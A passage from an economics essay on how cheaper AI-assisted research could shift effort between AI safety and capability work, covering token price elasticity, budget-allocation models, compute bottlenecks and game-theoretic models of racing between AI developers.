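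The most detailed figures for 2026 come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, the average price per token fell 83 percent, paid use rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Tokens correspond to the miles in the driving example, and computing power to the fuel. Spending is a rough guide to the computing power used, so the figures look like large-scale backfire.

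If only the price had changed, the elasticity would have been about 2.2. But models also improved during the year, and developers made more use of agents, which need many more tokens than a chat, so some of the growth would have happened even at constant prices.

The response to lower prices also seems to be weakening. EconoTimes reports that OpenRouter measured an elasticity of 5.5 from April to June but only 1.2 from October to mid-November. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose 39 percent and spending did not grow. Flat spending implies an elasticity of about 1, although Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes it as falling "ever closer to zero". At zero, spending would have fallen as fast as the price. Kedrosky also notes that OpenRouter is only part of the market and that its users are mostly developers and others who want the newest models.

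Other figures are broadly similar. In a panel of businesses that use the payments company Ramp, token use rose 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold (Tunguz, 2026, *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*). Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, but *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) argues that prices have fallen almost as fast as volume has grown.

Formal estimates of price elasticity are lower than the growth figures suggest. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of their paper, put the short-run elasticity just above 1 and saw limited scope for a Jevons paradox. *State of AI*, a 2026 OpenRouter study, reports a far weaker effect, with a model that costs 10 percent less getting only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. However, this estimate compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better. It also doesn't show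 how use changes when the whole market gets cheaper.

Greater efficiency has not left chips idle. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes how token prices fell in 2026 while the cost of renting AI chips rose.

### What cheaper research does to research effort

In research, results correspond to miles, and human and machine effort corresponds to fuel. If AI halves the effort per result and the elasticity of demand for results is 1.2, the formula gives 2.3 times as many results and 15 percent more total effort. An AI company's demand could well be that elastic. Like Jevons's ironmaster, the company can sell what its research produces and reinvest the profit, and it probably has many ideas that were not worth testing when testing took more effort.

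The same rebound can raise, lower or preserve safety's share of effort, because it does not determine how the company divides the extra effort between safety and capability. In the earlier example, the company puts 6 units of effort into safety and 94 into capability. Suppose the total rises to 115. If both grow in proportion, safety gets 6.9 units and keeps its 6 percent share. If all the extra effort goes to capability, safety's share falls to 5.2 percent, and if it all goes to safety, the share rises to 18 percent.

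A saving also doesn't necessarily stay with the people who made it. Jevons warned that coal saved in one use would go to others, and computing power inside an AI company can move the same way. If the company has a fixed number of chips and always has work for them, every hour of computing that a safety team saves goes to another experiment, which may belong to a capability team.

Cheaper safety research raises spending on safety only if demand for safety results has an elasticity above 1. Economists have estimated elasticities for gasoline, electricity and AI tokens, but for safety research we can only ask what would make demand elastic.

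For lower costs to raise total spending on safety research, the people who pay for it would have to want more than a fixed amount. If a company does safety research mainly to complete a set list of tests before each release, its elasticity of demand is close to zero, and halving the cost of the tests halves its spending. There would also have to be worthwhile projects that cost alone had ruled out, such as testing a model for deception throughout training instead of only at the end. And funders would have to be able to expand their budgets. A nonprofit with a fixed grant can get twice as many results when the cost halves, but it spends the same amount.

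AI would also have to make the whole result cheaper. If coding is 40 percent of the cost of a safety project and AI halves that part, the project becomes only 20 percent cheaper. With an elasticity of 1.2, the number of projects rises by 31 percent and total spending by about 5 percent. Spending on coding still falls by about a third, so a safety team could have programmers to spare while its budget grows. Spending on coding would rise only if the elasticity were above 3.

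Demand for safety research is most likely to be elastic where the results also improve a product. A company that can cheaply stop its model from inventing claims will win customers, which gives it a reason to pay for more of this research. Research on whether a future system might hide its aims brings in little revenue, so even at a much lower cost it will grow only if managers, donors or regulators want more of it.

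## What economic theory predicts when research becomes cheaper

AI makes both capability research and safety research cheaper, and an AI company funds both from the same budget. Economists have a standard model of how a buyer divides a fixed budget between two goods as their prices change. In this model, the effect on safety research depends on how much cheaper AI makes each kind of research and how readily the company substitutes one for the other.

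### One budget, two kinds of research

When AI lowers the cost of both safety and capability research, it has two effects on a head of research who has a fixed budget and values both kinds of progress. The budget can buy more of both (the income effect), and the head of research shifts purchases towards whichever has become relatively cheaper (the substitution effect). If capability research gets cheaper faster than safety research, the income effect increases the amount of safety work and the substitution effect reduces it.

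The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how strong the substitution effect is. If safety progress becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to capability progress, the company buys about s percent less safety progress per unit of capability progress. In the most common version of the model s is constant, and the head of research maximises

V = [a·S<sup>(s−1)/s</sup> + b·C<sup>(s−1)/s</sup>]<sup>s/(s−1)</sup>

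where S and C are the amounts of progress and a and b are the weights the head of research gives them. The best split is the one where an extra dollar adds as much to V in either field. That condition gives

S/C = k × (p<sub>S</sub>/p<sub>C</sub>)<sup>−s</sup>

where k depends only on s and the weights. Multiplying both sides by p<sub>S</sub>/p<sub>C</sub> turns amounts into spending:

safety spending ÷ capability spending = k × (p<sub>S</sub>/p<sub>C</sub>)<sup>1−s</sup>

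At s = 1 the exponent is zero, so the split of spending stays the same whatever happens to relative prices. When s is below 1, safety and capability are complements, meaning the company wants them together, and it spends a larger share on whichever has become relatively expensive. When s is above 1, they are substitutes, and the company spends a larger share on whichever has become relatively cheap.

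### A worked example

Suppose the company spends 6 units on safety and 94 on capability, and AI then speeds up capability research fourfold and safety research twofold. Both become cheaper, but the cost of safety progress relative to capability progress doubles.

| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Safety's share of spending | Safety output | Capability output | Safety output relative to capability |
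|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6.0% | 6 | 94 | 100% |
| 0 | 11.3% | 22.6 | 355 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 16.6 | 367 | 71% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 12.0 | 376 | 50% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 6.2 | 388 | 25% |

At s = 0.5, safety's share of spending rises by more than a third and the company produces nearly three times as much safety work, but capability work grows even more. Because the cost of safety work has doubled relative to that of capability work, safety spending would have to double relative to capability spending to keep up, and it rises by only 41 percent.

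If AI instead speeds up safety research fourfold and capability research twofold, then at s = 0.5 safety's share falls to 4.3 percent, while its output relative to capability research rises by 41 percent. A falling share is therefore not necessarily bad news, and a rising share may only mean that safety research has become more expensive relative to capability research.

At s = 2, the company buys only slightly more safety work than before, although each unit costs half as much. If s were above about 2.05, it would buy less than before. Whatever the value of s, safety work can grow relative to capability work in this model only if AI cuts the cost of safety research by more than it cuts the cost of capability research.

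This threshold of 1 is the same as the one for the elasticity of demand. If only safety research gets cheaper, its elasticity of demand in this model is 0.94s + 0.06 at the starting split. This is close to s because safety takes a small share of the budget.

### Complement or substitute

Nobody has estimated s for safety and capability research. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models developers who divide computing power between the two, argues that people are unlikely to buy a self-driving car that does not combine high performance with high safety. For products like this, s is probably well below 1.

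A requirement for release can have the same effect. If a company must do a fixed amount of safety work for each capability step before it can sell the result, s is 0, and safety's share rises to 11.3 percent in the example. But if a regulator instead requires the same 6 units of safety work each year, however fast the company's models improve, safety's share halves to 3 percent. Safety output relative to capability then falls to 24 percent of its starting level, which is about as bad as when s = 2.

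A company may fund research on hidden aims in future systems partly to improve its reputation or attract staff, and an impressive new model can do the same. That would make the research and the model closer to substitutes, so a single s for all safety research is probably too simple.

Keeping safety output in step with capability may also not be enough. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a 1 percent rise in performance can reduce safety by θ percent, so a stronger system needs more safety work to reach the same level of safety. If θ were 0.5, quadrupling performance would halve the safety that a given amount of safety work achieves. Even the company in the s = 0 row would then be falling behind on safety.

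### A growing budget

A real company's budget can grow because capability research earns money. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which better AI raises revenue, revenue pays for more chips, and more chips improve the AI. They report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, though outside investors still finance most of the companies' spending.

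A company that plans ahead counts the future revenue from capability research when it divides its budget. This revenue works like a rebate on capability research, and a larger rebate shifts spending away from safety unless safety and capability research are perfect complements. The 6 percent share presumably already reflects some of this effect.

Greater wealth could also change what people want. The constant-elasticity model doesn't allow for this, because doubling the budget doubles the amount of each good. In growth models by Charles Jones (2016) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. Research shifts towards safety if extra consumption quickly loses its value as people get richer but staying alive does not. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes from these models that societies will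 increasingly put safety ahead of growth. It also describes an argument for faster growth, which is that each year would be more dangerous but society would sooner become rich enough to "pivot hard to safety".

Even a mild effect of this kind would matter. If AI sped up both kinds of research fourfold, and the company bought 1.2 percent more safety progress for each 1 percent rise in what its budget can buy, safety's share would rise from 6 to about 7.9 percent.

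This probably does not carry over to a company. Jones and Aschenbrenner describe people who get less and less out of extra consumption, but a company's owners may value the next billion dollars of profit nearly as much as the last, particularly with rivals close behind. The timing of safety work is also disputed. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In Gan's baseline, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should be highest at the start and fall later, because early safety knowledge protects against every later danger. This result depends on assumptions that Jones and Aschenbrenner do not make, including that the danger ends once AI reaches a certain level.

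### Computing power as a second scarce input

The analysis so far assumes that a unit of spending buys a unit of research. In practice a company needs both labour and compute, and AI research assistants mostly add labour. What the extra labour achieves depends on a different elasticity of substitution, between research labour and research compute. If it is high, researchers with few chips can compensate with better ideas and smaller experiments. If it is near zero, extra labour adds little to their research until they get more chips.

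The table shows how research output grows when labour multiplies and compute stays fixed, assuming that the two start out equally important.

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Output with 4 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.3 times | 35 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

Modellers have often assumed a value for the elasticity of substitution. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), for instance, uses 1 in its growth model. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how much the companies increased compute per employee as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The increase was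 large, which gave an elasticity of 2.58.

However, the companies' largest models also grew, and larger models may need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to about zero. The two estimates have opposite implications for what extra labour can do, and Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which is right.

The data are weak because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute and assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and only 10 percent on final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

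If compute is the bottleneck, freed labour is most useful where compute is available or where the work needs little of it. This could help safety research, because many safety experiments are small, like the half-hour training runs that Chen and colleagues gave their agents, while a capability team already waiting for chips gains little from another engineer. But a safety team that wants to test the largest models faces the same shortage, and its extra researchers may achieve little until the company gives it more chips.

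AI labour also uses compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company that runs a thousand agents for capability research has therefore decided not to use the chips they run on for safety.

Moving compute to safety could still substantially affect relative progress. In Gan's model, capability research starts with 50 percent of the company's compute, and its pace varies with the square root of its share. Safety research starts with 5 percent, and half of its progress needs no dedicated compute. If the company moves 5 points from capability to safety, capability research slows by about 5 percent and safety research speeds up by about 21 percent. These figures follow from the response curves Gan chose, which nobody has checked against data on safety research.

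### Slow tasks and Baumol's effect

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy. Their goods become cheap, people buy only somewhat more of them, and spending moves to services that are hard to speed up. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treat tasks as complements, so output depends heavily on the slowest ones, and growth is limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their simulations, machines eventually do nearly all tasks, but workers still receive about two-thirds of income because their few remaining tasks are essential and expensive.

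The rise in safety's share of spending at s = 0.5 is an example of Baumol's effect, and it would continue if AI kept helping capability research more than safety research. If safety progress became ten times as expensive relative to capability progress as it was at the start, safety would take 17 percent of spending, but the ratio of safety output to capability output would fall to 32 percent of its starting level. At a hundred times, safety would take 39 percent of spending, and the ratio would fall to 10 percent of its starting level. Safety's large share in the company's accounts could then look like a sign of priority, but it would mainly reflect how far safety had fallen behind.

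Baumol's effect also applies within a research project. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 60 for coding and 40 for deciding what to test and judging the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 46 hours, and deciding and judging take up 87 percent of that time. The project as a whole is only 2.2 times as fast, and it would be only 2.5 times as fast if the coding took no time at all.

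For the same reason, one assistant can speed up two fields by different amounts. If it made 75 percent of the work in capability research nearly instant, that research would go four times as fast. If it did the same for only 50 percent of the work in safety research, safety research would go twice as fast. The worked example uses these speed-ups. Only evidence from actual projects can show whether safety research contains more slow tasks.

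Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. With coding agents, the gap between the increase in code and the increase in productivity is smaller. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that the eightfold rise in code merged per day at Anthropic implies that coding agents make an individual researcher more than twice as productive, which may still be far below eight times.

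Slow tasks need not limit research as rigidly as in the 100-hour project, because researchers can often do more of one task to make up for less of another. For example, they can run many experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives a ceiling on research output when people must still do some tasks and AI labour is unlimited. If AI can do half of all tasks, the ceiling is twice the original output when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is zero, 5.9 times at the paper's main value of 0.61, and about 59 times at 0.83, the top of the range considered.

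Aghion and colleagues add that as automation spreads, people move to the shrinking set of tasks that remain, so research can keep speeding up without new staff. Within a safety team, researchers would spend the freed hours deciding what to test and judging results. The company could still move some of the team elsewhere.

### How much cheaper capability research could become

AI also improves the tools of AI research, so the cost of capability research could keep falling and keep changing the relative price. Cunningham and colleagues work out when progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips. This happens if the product of three elasticities is above 1:

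- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

One analysis sets the elasticity of algorithms to research effort at 1, since both have grown about threefold a year. It estimates the elasticity of capability to algorithms at about 6.5, with capability measured on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On these estimates, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent.

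To estimate how close AI is to that threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity in a survey about another recent model, which comes to about 9 percent per point when spread over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising. In a research note also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

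Tadepalli's results are somewhat more favourable to acceleration, which sustains itself in 49 percent of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The main uncertainty is how fast AI gets more work out of each chip.

Cunningham and colleagues do not divide research between safety and capability. Their model helps predict how fast p<sub>C</sub> will fall, but it has no equivalent of s or p<sub>S</sub>. They leave the direction of research to future work, under the heading of directed technical change.

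### Innovation follows profit

The worked example takes the fourfold and twofold speed-ups as given, but companies partly choose them when they decide which research tools to build. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) sets out a simple framework for the theory of the same name, which explains such choices by profit. Innovators are drawn to technologies whose products sell at a high price (the price effect) and to technologies that many people can use (the market size effect). For example, a large rise in wages, as in continental Europe in the 1970s, may push companies towards technologies that favour capital.

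Developers have more reason to build tools for capability research than for safety research because the market for them is larger. If a company puts 94 units of effort into capability and 6 into safety, a tool that raises its capability researchers' output by 10 percent is worth nearly sixteen times as much to it as one that does the same for its safety researchers. A general coding agent helps both groups, but developers will probably tune it first for the work that most of its users do.

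The price effect could favour safety if safety results became scarce and someone would pay a lot for them. For example, a company that cannot release a finished model until it passes a safety test would pay heavily for a tool that speeds up the test. In the lecture slides *Directed Technological Change*, Acemoglu (2016) expects the market size effect to be stronger than the price effect in many cases, and the strength of both depends on the elasticity of substitution.

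This can reinforce the results of the simple model. If safety and capability are substitutes, cheaper capability research attracts more spending, which enlarges the market for capability tools and makes capability research cheaper still. If they are complements, then as safety falls behind, spending moves towards it and safety tools become more worthwhile to build.

Profit may also be a poor guide to what society needs. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu argues that innovation can systematically go in the wrong direction when it affects people other than the buyer and seller. Much of the harm from an unsafe AI system would fall on people outside the company that built it, so the company has too little reason to build safety tools unless liability, regulation or its own convictions give it more. Acemoglu estimates the key parameters from studies of several other fields, so his estimates do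 not measure the distortion in AI safety.

### Which numbers rest on data

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of research compute | about 6% | Anthropic's figure for one week in 2026 |
| Speed-ups of capability and safety research | 4 and 2 | assumed for the example |
| Elasticity between safety and capability | 0 to 2 | assumed for the example |
| Elasticity between research labour and compute | 2.58 or about 0 | estimated by Whitfill and Wu |
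| Elasticity between research tasks | 0.61 | taken by Tadepalli from a model of the whole economy |
| Gain in research productivity per index point | about 9% | calculated by Cunningham and colleagues from a staff survey |
| Share of research budgets spent on running AI researchers | unknown | no public data, according to Cunningham and colleagues |
| Gain in safety learning from doubling its compute | about 21% | assumed by Gan |

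In principle, one could calculate s from a company's spending split and the costs of safety and capability research at two dates. If safety research became twice as expensive relative to capability research and its share of spending rose from 6 to 8.3 percent, s would be 0.5. But a new law or a change of leadership could produce the same rise. Growing models complicated Whitfill and Wu's estimate for labour and compute in a similar way.

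A cheaper option would be to ask the people who set research budgets how they would divide the money if safety results cost half as much. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar survey for labour and compute, which would ask how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

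## What models of competition predict

A company that wants to spend its gains from AI on safety may not do so if a rival could overtake it. In the earlier example, where AI doubles all output, a company that moves half its capability effort to safety takes a year to complete each capability step, while one that moves none takes six months. If the two are rivals, the cautious company is a full step behind after a year and may also have lost customers and investors. Neither would fall behind if both moved half their capability effort to safety.

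Most models of this problem predict that some of the gains go to competition rather than safety work. They differ on how much, and on whether rivals can hold each other back.

### Racing to the Precipice

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

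A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

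s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

If μ is 1 and enmity is 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for different levels of enmity and knowledge, with μ still at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
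|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity never lowers the risk in this model. Having more teams usually raises it, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. In that case, weak teams take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams compete.

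The risk also rises when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

AI research assistants could change μ, which measures how far apart the teams' capabilities can be. If everyone can buy the same assistant and this halves μ, the risk with two teams at full enmity and no knowledge rises from 50 to 75 percent. If AI instead doubles every team's capability and precautions slow the teams no more than before, μ doubles and the risk falls to zero. The second case is probably too optimistic, because more capable systems may need more precautions.

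### More resources for every company

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models something closer to a general productivity gain. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The number of firms determines whether it also makes a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives.

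With few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk, because firms have room to pursue both aims. Above a critical number of firms, the effect reverses. AGI then has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm outside the race would also suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

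If AI assistants work like extra resources, the same productivity gain could lower the risk in an industry with few competitors and raise it in one with many. The comparison to extra resources is imperfect because assistants may help with speed more than with safety.

The effect of the number of competitors also varies between models. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that more players make a race less reckless, and that the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last.

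### When safer technology leads to more risk

Safety research can encourage developers to go faster. People may take more risk when an activity becomes safer, an effect economists call risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines this effect in a race between two states that can deploy a dangerous technology before they learn to control it.

Suppose a developer loses 100 points if there is a disaster and 50 if a rival wins the race. It can release a cautious system, which has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and otherwise wins half the time. Or it can release a powerful system, which has a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster and otherwise wins 80 percent of the time. The expected loss is about 29 points with the cautious system and 32.5 with the powerful one, so the developer releases the cautious system.

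Safety research then cuts the powerful system's risk to 15 percent. This lowers the system's expected loss to 23.5 points, so the developer switches to it, and the chance of disaster rises from 5 to 15 percent. A bigger advance that cut the risk to 3 percent would have made the world safer.

The result changes if the penalty for losing is 90 points. The developer then releases the powerful system from the start, and the same research lowers the risk from 25 to 15 percent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of safety research when competitors are not yet using the riskiest technology. The research helps more reliably once they are.

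How much risk a state takes also depends on its position in the race. If enmity is high, a trailing state that is fairly capable gambles on a risky technology, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If enmity is moderate or the trailing state is far behind, it avoids the gamble until it has caught up.

Trager, Emery-Xu and others built a related model of companies, which the group Modeling Cooperation turned into a web tool. In this model, competition can eliminate the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. The benefit returns once more performance becomes too expensive, because companies can then no longer trade safety for speed. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that a breakthrough would increase risk overall, since that requires restrictive assumptions. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, which Emery-Xu co-wrote, finds that subsidies for careful developers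 do not reliably improve safety if those developers are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

### Peltzman and car safety

The best-known claim of full risk compensation is about cars. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American rules requiring equipment such as seat belts had not reduced road deaths. In his account, better-protected drivers took more risks, so some car occupants survived but more pedestrians died.

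Later studies mostly found a much smaller effect. Robert Crandall and John Graham (1984) concluded that the rules had saved many lives and that changes in driving offset only part of the gain. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that seat belt use reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly.

Ordinary drivers are a reassuring comparison, but they get no prize for arriving first and they suffer in their own crashes. Racing drivers do compete for a prize, and Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock car series, drove more recklessly as their cars became safer.

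Gan (2026) calculates a partial offset for AI in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but a company that arrives late is less likely to win the commercial prize. In the baseline, each company puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

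If safety research became 25 percent more productive and companies kept to their old speed, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But the companies would raise capability research to 61 percent of compute, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. The shift would cancel about a quarter of the safety gain, and at most about a third for larger productivity improvements.

These percentages are illustrative. Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the competition so that the model reproduces the 50 percent research share. The model also leaves out revenue from services, so its companies lose nothing when they take compute away from customers. A real company would lose revenue, so it might speed up less.

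### Whether rivals can restrain each other

In Gan's model of three companies, one that slows down alone achieves little. If it cuts capability research almost to zero, the level that would be best for all three together, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. If a rule bound all three to that level, the risk would be 6 percent.

The companies in this model each choose one research share and keep it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that can change speed at any time in response to each other. A shared safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate, and there is a danger of disaster whenever the leading company is above it. Both companies race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader waits for safety to catch up, because racing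 would risk its own future profits. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can be an equilibrium, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain in this model, because companies that stay at the threshold can advance faster. A productivity gain in safety research could therefore slow a race, though it could also speed one up. Companies may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as they can. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities, because a company can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

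Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also shows that openness can help. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and trusts the other to act rationally, one can stop knowing that the other will follow. If news of a stop travels too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. Armstrong and colleagues reach a less hopeful conclusion about information, partly because the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so no team can reward another's caution later.

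Models also differ on whether greater danger deters racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which players are undeterred however large the shared catastrophe is. Fudenberg and Koh find that enough danger rules out perpetual racing. The effect of danger depends largely on whether a company believes its own restraint would make the catastrophe less likely.

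Company leaders describe the problem in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh report that when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. By September, both publicly supported slowing down together.

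Financial pressure, however, favors work on better models over safety work. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, which they would have to justify by continually improving their models. Goldman Sachs expected more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over five years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project, told Mills that he does not think companies can scale AI safely, while Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, thinks people can work out how to do it.

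### How competition can reward safety

Race models usually assume that safety slows a company down and earns it nothing until the race ends. Many customers, however, will pay for a system that makes fewer harmful mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies with a booking chatbot. Each business loses money when its chatbot gives bad advice, and a safer chatbot helps it take sales from its rivals. Competition generally leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit.

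The company that supplies the model may still invest too little, because it collects only part of the benefit. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. Customers can't easily detect these risks, so they have little reason to pay to prevent them.

Insurers could reward safety by charging less to companies with better evidence that their systems are safe. This would work best for common accidents, which insurers can price from experience. The losses from a catastrophe could exceed what any insurer can pay.

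Regulators can change the race more directly, because no company falls behind its rivals by meeting a safety requirement that applies to all of them. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level raises investment, though a strict one may slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. Liability for harm would also give companies a reason to be careful, as long as they expect to survive an accident and pay for the harm.

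Staff have some power too. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, and he told Mills that employees at AI companies keep debating whether they should stop. If skilled researchers refuse to work for careless companies, neglecting safety slows a company down. AI assistants may weaken this pressure, since a company whose agents do most of the research can more easily replace people who leave.

A company that is well ahead can also be careful without losing the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when every team knows all teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4, and a lead of 0.5 or more gives full safety. A company that keeps its best research assistant to itself might build such a lead and use it to be more careful. But it could also use the lead to win more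 of the market, and a capable rival that fell behind might take more risks, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

Finally, companies lose less by sharing safety results than by sharing capability results. A company that publishes a better test for deception lowers the chance that a rival's system causes a disaster, and it gives away little of its lead. If AI makes such results easy to produce, one company's work could benefit all of them. But each company may wait for another to do the work, and companies are less likely to share a result that also improves their products.

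In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that an advantage for the first company to market can cause premature releases, but that companies may instead delay to learn from their rivals' experience.

### Which assumptions have been tested

The predictions depend most on how much a company gains by being first, how much speed it loses by being careful, and whether its rivals see and respond to what it does. If customers can easily switch to a better model that arrives later, being first is worth less and a company has more room for safety. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that the competition between the United States and China is not a race.

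Direct tests of these models are rare. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a game that about 340 people played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

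The researchers predicted that players would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

In analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but the statistical evidence was weaker. These results support the assumption that competitors respond to each other, which matters for both racing and restraint.

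Unlike in AI development, a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risks. The players also never received a productivity gain to divide between speed and safety. A closer test would double both players' resources partway through a game with a shared risk of disaster and record how much of the increase they spent on safety.

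## What experiments and surveys show workers do with time saved by AI

Office workers and programmers who use AI often gain time, unlike the players in the race experiment, and since 2023 economists have studied how they use it. Most workers who save time say they spend it on other tasks, and few report much extra leisure. The studies disagree on whether total working hours fall, rise or stay the same, and workers are bad at estimating how much time they save.

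### An AI assistant in 66 companies

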